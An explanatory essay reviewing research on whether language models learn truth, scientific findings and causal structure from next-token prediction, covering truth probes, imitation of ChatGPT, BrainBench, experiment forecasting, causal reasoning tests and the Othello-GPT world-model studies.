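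Joshi and colleagues' first evidence comes from testing Alpaca, an early open model trained to follow instructions, on the misconception questions in TruthfulQA. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be true. The probe used only activations from the question, before Alpaca began its answer. Its F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%, which is above chance but far from reliable. The probe beat chance in all but one of the six largest question categories, so it was not just learning which topics Alpaca was good at.

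This result shows that some feature of a question, not necessarily truth, predicts whether the answer will be true. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that the probe probably detects the question's style or its false assumptions. If so, the result supports the argument about expert style at least as much as it counts against it.

They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others. The training questions had no factual connection to the test questions, so the model could not have learned the test answers from them.

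| Further training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) | 24% | 15% | 45% |

Training on true answers about blood types made the model more truthful about the weather. Training on ordinary trivia did not have this effect, so practice in answering questions cannot explain the gain. Joshi and colleagues conclude that Alpaca already had a truthful persona and that the training taught it to adopt that persona more often. Training on a fifth as many questions as TruthfulQA contains produced nearly the full gain, which fits this explanation.

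The last column of the table supports the idea less. On 83 misconceptions from another benchmark, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, with a margin of error of about ten. TruthfulQA questions also share patterns that a model could learn without a concept of truth. Many contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues admit. But training on false answers lowered the score on the other benchmark by 24 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore shows fairly clearly that the model has a general tendency towards popular falsehoods and that training can strengthen it. It shows less clearly that the same amount of training can make the model truthful outside TruthfulQA.

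To test where such a tendency comes from, the researchers created artificial text in which each line named a source and gave an equation. Every operator had a true and a false meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. Sources A and B were usually right about all four operators, and source C was usually wrong about all of them. Source G was usually right about three operators, but the training text contained nothing from G about the fourth. When the model had to predict G's equations for the fourth operator, it favoured the true meaning.

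In a second version of this world, A, B and C were each right about two operators, with little overlap. Every operator's true meaning still appeared in the text, but no source was right about everything. The model now predicted that G would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the source most similar to G was wrong about it. The model generalized truthfulness to a new topic only when the same sources were right across topics.

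Joshi and colleagues also used probes to read results from the model's activations before it answered. The probes recovered the true result with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false result with 79% to 96%, whether or not the source was reliable. Accuracy was below 50% for the result of an unrelated operation. The model seems to compute both results and then output the one that fits the source. If large models work the same way, further training could make them more truthful by changing which result they output, without teaching them new facts. But this evidence comes from a four-layer network, and each equation came with the name of its source. On the web, a model has to infer the source from the writing.

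The persona hypothesis is also limited by its definition of truth. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with facts most experts in a field accept. A model that has learned a truthful persona in this sense has learned to predict what reliable people believe, which gives the right answer to most questions but can't help with those on which reliable people are mistaken.

### How a truth signal could form

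A formal tone could partly define a persona, so the persona hypothesis cannot show whether a model could learn about truth apart from style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a toy world without style. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who says that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat.

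Each training sequence has four parts, x, y, x′ and y′. The first two might be "the capital of France" and "Paris", and the last two "Churchill's nationality" and "British". A hidden variable T decides whether a sequence is true. If T is 1, both y and y′ are correct, and if T is 0, the data generator draws both at random from all possible answers. The model never receives T but can infer it. Once it has memorised that the capital of France is Paris, it can infer from a sequence that begins "the capital of France, Rome" that T is almost certainly 0, and that y′ will be random too.

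Suppose 80% of sequences are true and there are many possible answers, say A of them. A model that ignores T gives the correct y′ a probability of about 0.8 and each of the others about 0.2/A. Its average loss on y′, using natural logarithms, is

0.8 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.2 × (−ln(0.2/A)) = 0.50 + 0.2 × ln A

A model that knows T predicts y′ with certainty in true sequences, with zero loss, and gives every answer a probability of 1/A in false ones. Its average loss is 0.2 × ln A. Knowing T therefore lowers the average loss by 0.50 nats (the unit for losses in natural logarithms), or 0.72 bits. This reduction is the entropy of T, the average uncertainty that knowing T removes. It is largest when half of the sequences are true, at 0.69 nats, and drops to 0.06 nats when 99% are. This is one way the loss can indirectly reward a model for tracking truth.

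Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a network with a single layer can detect a false statement. By the time the network has to predict y′, it has added up contributions from x and y. Simplified, the sum for "the capital of France, Rome" is

− France + Italy + Paris − Rome

where each word stands for its own direction in the network's activations. The contribution of France includes the capital it expects, Paris, and the contribution of Rome includes the country it belongs to, Italy. For "the capital of France, Paris" the sum is

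− France + France + Paris − Paris

and everything cancels. A true statement thus leaves a smaller total than a false one. The network then applies normalisation, a standard step that scales every total to the same length. Because true sequences have smaller totals, this step enlarges whatever else they contain, including the prediction for y′. The prediction becomes confident after a true statement and spreads out after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their simplified network, a straight boundary can separate true from false sequences after normalisation but not before it.

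Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sequences of which 99% were true, and it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct y′ with near certainty, even in false sequences, where y′ was random. Its activations began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, it became less confident after false statements. The second phase came later when a higher proportion of sequences were true. When all of them were true, it never came, although it did in the simplified network, which has to give x, y and x′ equal weight when it predicts y′. A network that can learn its own weights soon concentrates on x′ and ignores x and y, which the researchers suggest may explain the difference.

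### Checks on larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, annotators had labelled about 2% of events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But labels of this kind usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article reports that a strike and a summit were cancelled, both events could be labelled false even though the article is accurate. The result therefore shows that denials cluster, but doesn't establish that errors do.

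Their tests on existing models are more convincing. They gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, simple sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was about four and a half times higher after two true sentences than after two false ones. They then shifted the model's activations in the direction that separates true from false statements, which tended to raise the probability of the correct answer even after false sentences. The model therefore behaves as if falsehoods predict more falsehoods, as expected from the toy model.

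The language model Pythia-6.9B shows a more gradual version of the two phases. After 3,000 training steps, it completed 24% of test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the end of training, at 143,000 steps, these figures had risen to 88% and 0.83. But the truth signal started to grow before the model had finished memorising, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that normalisation produced it. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes to such a signal.

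More training does not always make a model better at separating truth from plausibility. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at different points in training. They showed each copy correctly labeled examples of true claims that sound true, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", and false claims that sound false. They then asked it to label claims that sound false but are true, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there", or the reverse. A copy that judges claims by how true they sound will get these wrong.

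Performance on this test repeatedly rose and fell during training, while scores on ordinary benchmarks remained stable. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings in a test where the correct answers to the sample sums happened to be 1, 2 and 3, and a model could either do the next sum or continue the pattern by answering 4. OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. They think general and shallow ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and the most recent training text may determine which one the model uses. Larger models had fewer problems on easier tasks but showed the same swings on harder ones.

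These copies had been trained on trillions of tokens, so too little training does not explain the swings. The model may be changing only which clue it uses to answer, so the swings don't show that it loses its knowledge of Mercury and then regains it. In either case, training on prediction alone did not reliably lead to true answers when the true answer differed from the one that sounded true.

### Consistent falsehoods from reliable sources

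In the toy world of Ravfogel and colleagues, false answers are random, like the errors that Krestnikov's largest models learned to discount. If false sequences instead always used the same wrong answers, so that the capital of France was always Rome and the capital of Spain was always Lisbon, tracking T would still lower the loss. If 80% of sequences are true, a model that ignores T has a loss of 0.50 nats on y′, and one that tracks T has a loss of zero. The model would learn that there are two kinds of sequence, but the calculation would be the same if the labels "true" and "false" were swapped. The true answers would be distinguished only by being more common, and in another corpus the false answers could be more common.

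In practice, a system of false statements has to be consistent with other facts as well as with itself. Someone who believes that Rome is in France will eventually write about a train journey that makes no sense. Krestnikov tested a version of this idea by adding steps to the mathematics problems to check results against other parts of mathematics. With a consistent false rule, the smallest models preferred the correct solution in 71% of pairs with the checks and 47% without them. This experiment measured only paired comparisons, which overstated the effect elsewhere and may do so here. The idea is still plausible, and it suggests that prediction should deal best with falsehoods that conflict with many other things people write about, and worst with those that few other facts bear on.

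The number of human chromosomes is an example of the second kind. From the 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that people have 48 chromosomes instead of 46. The error was internally consistent, since textbooks also gave 24 pairs and 24 chromosomes in each sperm cell. The people who repeated it were competent, wrote in a formal style and were right about most other things. Little else in the biology of the time depended on the exact count, so other text would rarely have contradicted the error.

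The biology texts of 1950 would have given a language model no evidence that the human chromosome count of 48 was wrong, because the error was consistent and came from the most reliable sources available. If the model had worked like the toy network, it would have memorised 48, treated "humans have 46 chromosomes" as a mismatch, and assigned a lower probability to the rest of the document being accurate. Researchers corrected the count by preparing cells in a better way and counting again. Models now give the right number because biologists accepted the new count and rewrote their textbooks, so later texts gave 46 as consistently, and from sources as reliable, as earlier texts had given 48.

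## Expert style with and without correct findings

A model trained on the biology textbooks of 1950 would have learned the experts' style along with their error. Premise 3 concerns a different case, in which a model writes like an expert without learning what the experts found. Researchers have tested this case by improving a model's style and checking whether it also gets more facts right, and by changing the finding in a text while keeping its style fixed.

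### Models that copied ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training small open models on its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) measured what this training achieves. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests, most of them from conversations users had posted online.

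About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style in some detail. On prompts where ChatGPT wrote a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts a second time, it wrote a list 83% of the time. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the tone as authoritative in 57% of the original LLaMA's answers and 98% of the imitation model's, the same share as for ChatGPT.

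The results for factual accuracy were different. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions about people, places and things in Wikipedia.

| Further training | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of requests | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

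One user asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a program by trial and error, but actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct. The imitation model's answer had the same kind of opening, list and closing summary, but it included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic.

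The fall from 20 to 15 could reflect a change in how the model answers rather than a loss of facts. Natural Questions gives credit for answers that match the reference exactly, and training on chat teaches a model to write paragraphs. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that the conversational style of the training data conflicts with what the benchmarks require. Some of the gain from the 6,000 factual questions may likewise come from practice in giving short answers. The scores do show that the models came to sound like ChatGPT without coming closer to it in factual knowledge.

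This is good evidence that a model can learn style without the knowledge behind it, and that style is much easier to learn. It is weaker evidence about next-token training on the experts' own text, because the imitation data amounted to roughly a thousandth of LLaMA's original training data. That little text could not be expected to contain most of ChatGPT's knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger base model improved the results far more than adding imitation data did.

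Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, has since transferred more than style. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 answers from its R1 model, most of them worked solutions that the company had filtered for correctness. The smaller models became much better at competition mathematics. Their base models were far stronger than the LLaMA of 2023, so they may already have had most of the necessary knowledge and learned from R1 how to use it. The 2023 result therefore holds for small models trained on a broad mixture of chat, but does not generalise to all imitation.

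### Two abstracts with different results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) kept the style fixed instead. Neuroscientists changed the results in 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts from 2023, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". They left the background and methods alone and made sure that the new version did not contradict itself. Anyone taking the test, called BrainBench, sees both versions and has to pick the original.

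The models made their choice by perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(loss)

when the loss is in natural logarithms. When it is in bits, perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss. A model that pays 2 bits a token has a perplexity of 4, so it is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's answer.

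A very small difference in perplexity can decide the answer. Suppose an abstract has 250 tokens with an average loss of 2 bits, and the two versions differ in one word. The model gives that word a probability of 0.6 in the original and 0.4 in the altered version. If the loss on the other tokens is the same, the perplexities are about 4.000 and 4.006, and the model gets the item right. Premise 1 was about how little the finding contributes to the loss, as with the single word in the drug trial. The BrainBench score depends only on whether that contribution has the right sign, not on its size.

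Fifteen models averaged 81.4% on a neuroscience test where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists who took it averaged 63.4%, and 66.2% on items where they rated their own expertise highest. The experts had ten years of experience on average, but each worked alone, and pooling several experts' answers would probably have raised their score. Even so, the gap is large, and the models led in all five branches of neuroscience tested.

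Chat models did worse than their base models. This fits Demski's complaint that chat training damages the underlying statistical model, but it may also mean that perplexity is a poorer measure of what a chat model knows. The models were right more often when the two perplexities were further apart. Luo and colleagues call this calibration, though it is a weaker result than showing that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

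### Had the models read the answers?

The abstracts were public by the end of 2023, so the originals might have been in a model's training data. Luo and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing each text's perplexity with how much zlib, an ordinary compression program, could shrink it. If a text has low perplexity but zlib compresses it badly, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not.

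The check offers only limited reassurance. For some models, the researchers knew which scientific articles had been in the training data, and the check gave much the same results for those articles as for articles that had not. The method can apparently detect a speech that appears thousands of times on the web, but not an abstract that appeared once in the training data. In a second check, models did not tend to do better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have circulated as preprints before training ended.

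In the most convincing check, Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience published between 2002 and 2022, excluding preprints and all the test abstracts. The smallest model, with 124 million weights, scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The largest, with 774 million, scored 72%, with a margin of error of about six points on 200 items. The training data was almost entirely neuroscience, and the models had no later training on correct answers, so they learned something about which results go with which experiments from next-token prediction alone.

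That counts against a strong reading of premise 3, on which a model learns a field's style but none of its findings. It doesn't count against the weaker reading, because the 774-million-weight model still rated the false abstract as more likely than the true one in more than a quarter of cases.

### Causes, or patterns in the literature

A model could have chosen correctly because it had learned how the brain works or because it had learned what neuroscientists usually report. Luo and colleagues investigated part of this question by removing context. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentence containing the result, without the background and methods, and they also did worse when the surrounding sentences came from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience. They were therefore using details of the particular study, not just a general sense that "impairs" follows "lesion"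 more often than "improves" does.

But an abstract's background can hint at the result, because researchers write it after they know what they found. If a drug turned out to protect neurons, they will probably open with earlier work on neuroprotection. A model could pick up on this framing without being able to infer anything from the experimental design. Removing the background removes both the framing and the scientific context, so the test can't separate their effects.

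Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) followed up in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* by training GPT-2 models on the same literature with every text reversed letter by letter, so that "increases" became "sesaercni". A model trained this way receives a study's conclusion first and then predicts its results, methods and background. These models did at least as well on BrainBench as models trained on normal text, and the largest beat the human experts. The researchers concluded that language models are general pattern-learning machines whose success is weak evidence about whether they process language as people do.

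In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) corrected flaws in the comparison. The forward and backward models had divided text into different tokens, and the training had left out the marker that begins each text, so the two kinds of model were not scoring quite the same sequences. After fixing these errors and training 27 new models, they still found no significant difference on BrainBench between forward and backward training.

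It is tempting to take this as proof that the models learned only correlations, since a correlation has no direction and a cause does. The mathematics in the 2025 paper points to a different reading. By the chain rule,

p(insulin) × p(lowers | insulin) = p(lowers) × p(insulin | lowers)

and the same holds for a whole abstract in any order. Two perfect models, one trained forwards and one backwards, would therefore give every abstract the same probability and make the same choices. That would be true if they had learned the causal workings of the brain and equally true if they had learned which phrases occur together. The reversal shows that a model does not need to follow a study from method to result, as a reader does, in order to judge whether they fit. It cannot show what the judgement rests on.

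A more telling test would change the cause, for example by replacing a drug that activates a receptor with one that blocks it, and leave the rest of the background alone. A model with causal knowledge should then often switch to the opposite result, while a model that relied on the authors' framing should not. BrainBench changes only results, so it does not test for causal validity. It also counts the published result as correct even if the study would fail to replicate.

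### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Technical prose easily impresses crowd workers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether specialists judge better than crowd workers when they have only a proposal to read. In an earlier experiment, specialists in natural language processing had scored research ideas from an AI system higher than ideas from human researchers. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and all the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models.

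For the new study, 43 researchers carried out one idea each. They chose a topic, and the organisers randomly assigned them an idea on it without revealing its origin. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the AI system. The researchers could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper. Without knowing the origin of the ideas, 58 reviewers scored the papers from 1 to 10.

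| Average score | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost nearly two points overall and the human ideas about 0.6, and the drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas' final averages were also lower than the human ideas' on all four, but these differences were not statistically significant when each project had one average score. The AI ideas therefore lost the lead they had at the proposal stage, but it is less certain that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

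Poor execution does not seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups about equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Some AI proposals called for more than anyone could do in three months, such as recruiting native speakers of several languages to judge the output, and in six projects the researchers replaced human judges with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

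The reviewers' comments suggest a simpler reason. Many of them assumed at the proposal stage that the method would work, and scored the paper it would then make. One wrote that the value of an AI idea was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". Reviewers who saw results also noticed missing comparisons, weak metrics and high computing costs. So the specialists were probably misled more by how plausible the AI proposals' methods were than by the prose, and fewer of those methods worked than the scores implied. The AI proposals that reviewers found more exciting even tended to become somewhat less exciting projects.

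Expert readers thus cannot reliably judge expert-sounding claims about experiments that nobody has run. The ideas came from a system that is now two years old and covered only prompting, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models or other fields.

### Predicting which experiments will work

Proposals are hard to judge by reading, but models may be able to learn to forecast their results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. In a comparison with human experts, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Groups of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on each prediction, were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The paper also reports a test on 35 unpublished ideas from a study of AI-generated research.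 The system could not have memorised the results of these ideas, but 35 are too few to measure its accuracy precisely.

Training on outcomes appears to matter more here than general ability. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), researchers built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, labelled the winner of each pair, and trained models with 8 billion weights on them. These small models then beat frontier models at picking winners. Their training labels recorded which idea had won, information that ordinary text supplies only occasionally. Similarly, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 past experiments, which improved the models' predictions for unseen studies.

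Results in the natural sciences are more modest. *SciPredict* (2026) asked frontier models, without web access, to predict the outcomes of experiments. They were right between 14% and 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for specialists in the relevant field. These figures aren't directly comparable with BrainBench's 81.4%, because choosing between two finished abstracts is much easier. Framing could also explain part of the difference, since a model that sees only a planned experiment gets no help from a background section written afterwards. Unlike the models' confidence, the experts' confidence was a good guide to whether they were right.

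*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a model that reasons well in writing about an experiment may still predict its result poorly.

The most impressive forecasts have been in social science. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans and asked GPT-4 to answer as the participants would. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, which was at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. In the version *Nature* published in 2026, the correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cutoff.

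The same version reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. Its predictions could still correlate highly with the true effects, since the correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly twice the true effect. GPT-4 was good at predicting which message would persuade people more, but worse at predicting how much it would persuade them. The subject also suits a language model unusually well, because survey experiments measure what people say after reading something, and the model's training text consists largely of things people have said.

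### When expert style is evidence of knowledge

A style is weaker evidence of knowledge when writers who lack the knowledge often use it too. Gudibande and colleagues found that ChatGPT used an authoritative tone in 98% of its answers and the original LLaMA in 57%. If an answer is equally likely to have come from either model, an authoritative tone multiplies the odds in favour of ChatGPT by 98/57, or about 1.7, which raises the probability that ChatGPT wrote it from 50% to about 63%. After LLaMA was trained on ChatGPT's answers, it also used an authoritative tone in 98% of its answers. The ratio was then 1, so the tone was no evidence of which model had written an answer, even though the gap in knowledge remained.

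For human authors, the ratio is usually well above 1, and training on a field's literature preserves some of this connection between style and knowledge. The GPT-2 models that learned to write neuroscience from journal articles also learned something about its results, and the larger models learned more. A base model's fluent answer about a well-studied subject therefore deserves some trust, for much the same reason that a fluent specialist's answer does.

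The connection between expert style and correct findings weakens when developers train the style separately, as they do whenever they fine-tune a model on polished answers. It also weakens when the question is new, because a specialist's prose reflects what the specialist has read, which can't include the results of an experiment nobody has run. The expert groups who compared AI research ideas presumably knew the vocabulary as well as anyone, but their forecasts were no better than chance. For such forecasts, a person's or model's record on earlier experiments is better evidence than the quality of the explanation.

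## Predicting a sequence without learning its causes

Nicotine-stained fingers help predict lung cancer, but cleaning them would not prevent it. Part of premise 3 is that a model can master expert text by learning correlations like this one, without learning what causes what.

### Observing and intervening

P(Y | X) is the probability of Y when X happens to be true. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X true, regardless of what would normally determine X. An invented town where hot and cold days are equally common will illustrate how much the two can differ.

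| | Hot days | Cold days |
|---|---|---|
| High ice-cream sales | 90% | 10% |
| High drownings | 80% | 20% |

Heat raises both, and sales have no effect on drownings. But nine out of ten days with high sales are hot, so

P(high drownings | high sales) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Now suppose the council hands out ice-cream vouchers every day, which keeps sales high in any weather. High sales no longer indicate a hot day, and

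P(high drownings | do(high sales)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

A model trained on the town's ordinary records would learn the figure of 0.74, which is correct for forecasting. The same figure would mislead a council that hoped to prevent drownings by banning ice cream. Drownings are high on 26% of days with low sales, so the council would expect a ban to reduce the share of days with high drownings from 50% to 26%, but the share would stay at 50%.

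Longer records would not help, because they would fit equally well with a world in which ice-cream sales heat the air and the heat causes drownings. If 90% of high-sales days and 10% of low-sales days are hot in that world, every combination of sales, weather and drownings is as common as before, but forcing sales up would now give 0.74. We reject this possibility because we know from outside the town's records that ice cream doesn't change the weather. The causal hierarchy theorem shows more generally that, without further assumptions, observations almost never determine what an intervention would do. A model can therefore reach the lowest possible loss on the records whichever of the two worlds produced them.

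### Causal parrots

Language models nevertheless answer many causal questions correctly. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, attribute this to text that already contains the results of other people's causal reasoning. For example, a language model can get from Wikipedia the fact that altitude lowers temperature, which a researcher could work out by analysing measurements from many mountain towns.

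They formalize this idea as a "meta" causal model, whose ordinary observations include causal facts about another system. For example, countries that eat more chocolate per head also have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.79. Wealth probably explains both. A model could not learn that from data on chocolate and prizes, but it could from an article on the subject, which it learns to predict like any other text.

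Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gives a correct causal answer, it does so because the fact was in its training data and repeating it lowered the loss. They accept that tracing the facts behind each answer to prove this is hardly feasible, so they instead tested how well models answered causal questions. One set of 20 questions covered causal chains, such as "If A causes B and B causes C does A cause C?"

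| Model | Correct, question only | Correct, with worked examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 20% | 80% |
| Luminous (Aleph Alpha) | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-3 | 45% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | not reported |

The improvements for OPT and Luminous mean little, because the examples led these models to give the same answer to nearly every question, and always answering "yes" scores 75%. GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, since an earlier version of the study was already online. But it also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things, with names like "Quab" and "Wahrg".

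Quabs are made up, so reference works don't describe what they cause, and the strictest form of the conjecture, that every correct answer repeats a stored fact, looks too strong. But the questions state all the causal links, so they test only whether the model can combine links, not whether it can discover one.

If we only want a model's text to be causally valid, it is enough for the model to repeat correct causal explanations. Most people also learned that altitude lowers temperature by being told. The parrot argument is stronger when the explanations in the training text are wrong or missing. A model trained mostly on text by people who blamed lung cancer on nicotine stains would repeat that mistake, and it would have no explanation to repeat about a drug that nobody has tested.

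### Five laws of gravity

Researchers can train a model on data that contain no explanations to see what it learns without being told the causes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with data about planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They had the example of Kepler and Newton in mind. Kepler could predict planetary positions very accurately from geometric patterns, such as the elliptical shape of orbits. Newton's laws explained those patterns and also applied to problems other than orbits.

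The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They then trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet does not move.

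They then trained the transformer a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its position. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. If the transformer had based its orbit predictions on something like Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to learn to predict the force. But its force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. The researchers also gave the transformer's predictions for five random samples of solar systems to a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers.

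| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. As a check, the researchers gave a very simple predictor the true masses, distances and velocities and put its output through the same procedure. The program then recovered Newton's law for all five samples, so the search did not cause the earlier failures.

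The failure may be partly because the orbital positions contained almost no information about planetary masses, although the force depends on them. A planet's mass hardly affects its own path around a much heavier sun, and the simulation ignored the pull of planets on one another. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two true forces from each test orbit in the further training, so that only the distance still varied within an orbit. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula for its predictions was m₁ × e^(−r), which is simpler but still wrong.

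Vafa and colleagues tested three general-purpose models, which should have an advantage because their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro five simulated orbits of 450 positions each. They included the true size of the force at ten positions in each prompt and asked for the rest, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within an orbit, so a model that used Newton's law would only have had to estimate one number. Most of the predictions were poor. This was a small test of models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but it suggests that a model can have read a law very often without applying it to unlabelled data that obey it.

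### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves such as "E3". The network never received the rules or a picture of the board.

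After training on 20 million random games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy only on games that didn't begin with it. When tested on games that began with that move, this copy predicted an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

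Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the network's activations. The best misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But a probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, a problem that also affects probes for truth. The researchers therefore changed the activations in the middle of a calculation until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. If the network relied on this internal board, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board.

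Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network was not just reproducing moves from similar games.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the internal board was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A linear probe using those categories was 99.6% accurate, and adding a single direction to the activations flipped a disc at least as reliably as the original method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven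 language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the models' board features were very similar.

The network also seems to take shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so cruder rules may suffice. Changing the network's internal board still changes its predictions at that stage, which suggests that it uses several methods at once.

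Vafa and colleagues repeated their test with Othello and got a less favourable result. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained each model on 100 labelled move sequences. A model that represents boards should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer pretrained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that had not been pretrained scored 0.71. The pretrained transformer also tended to give different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves.

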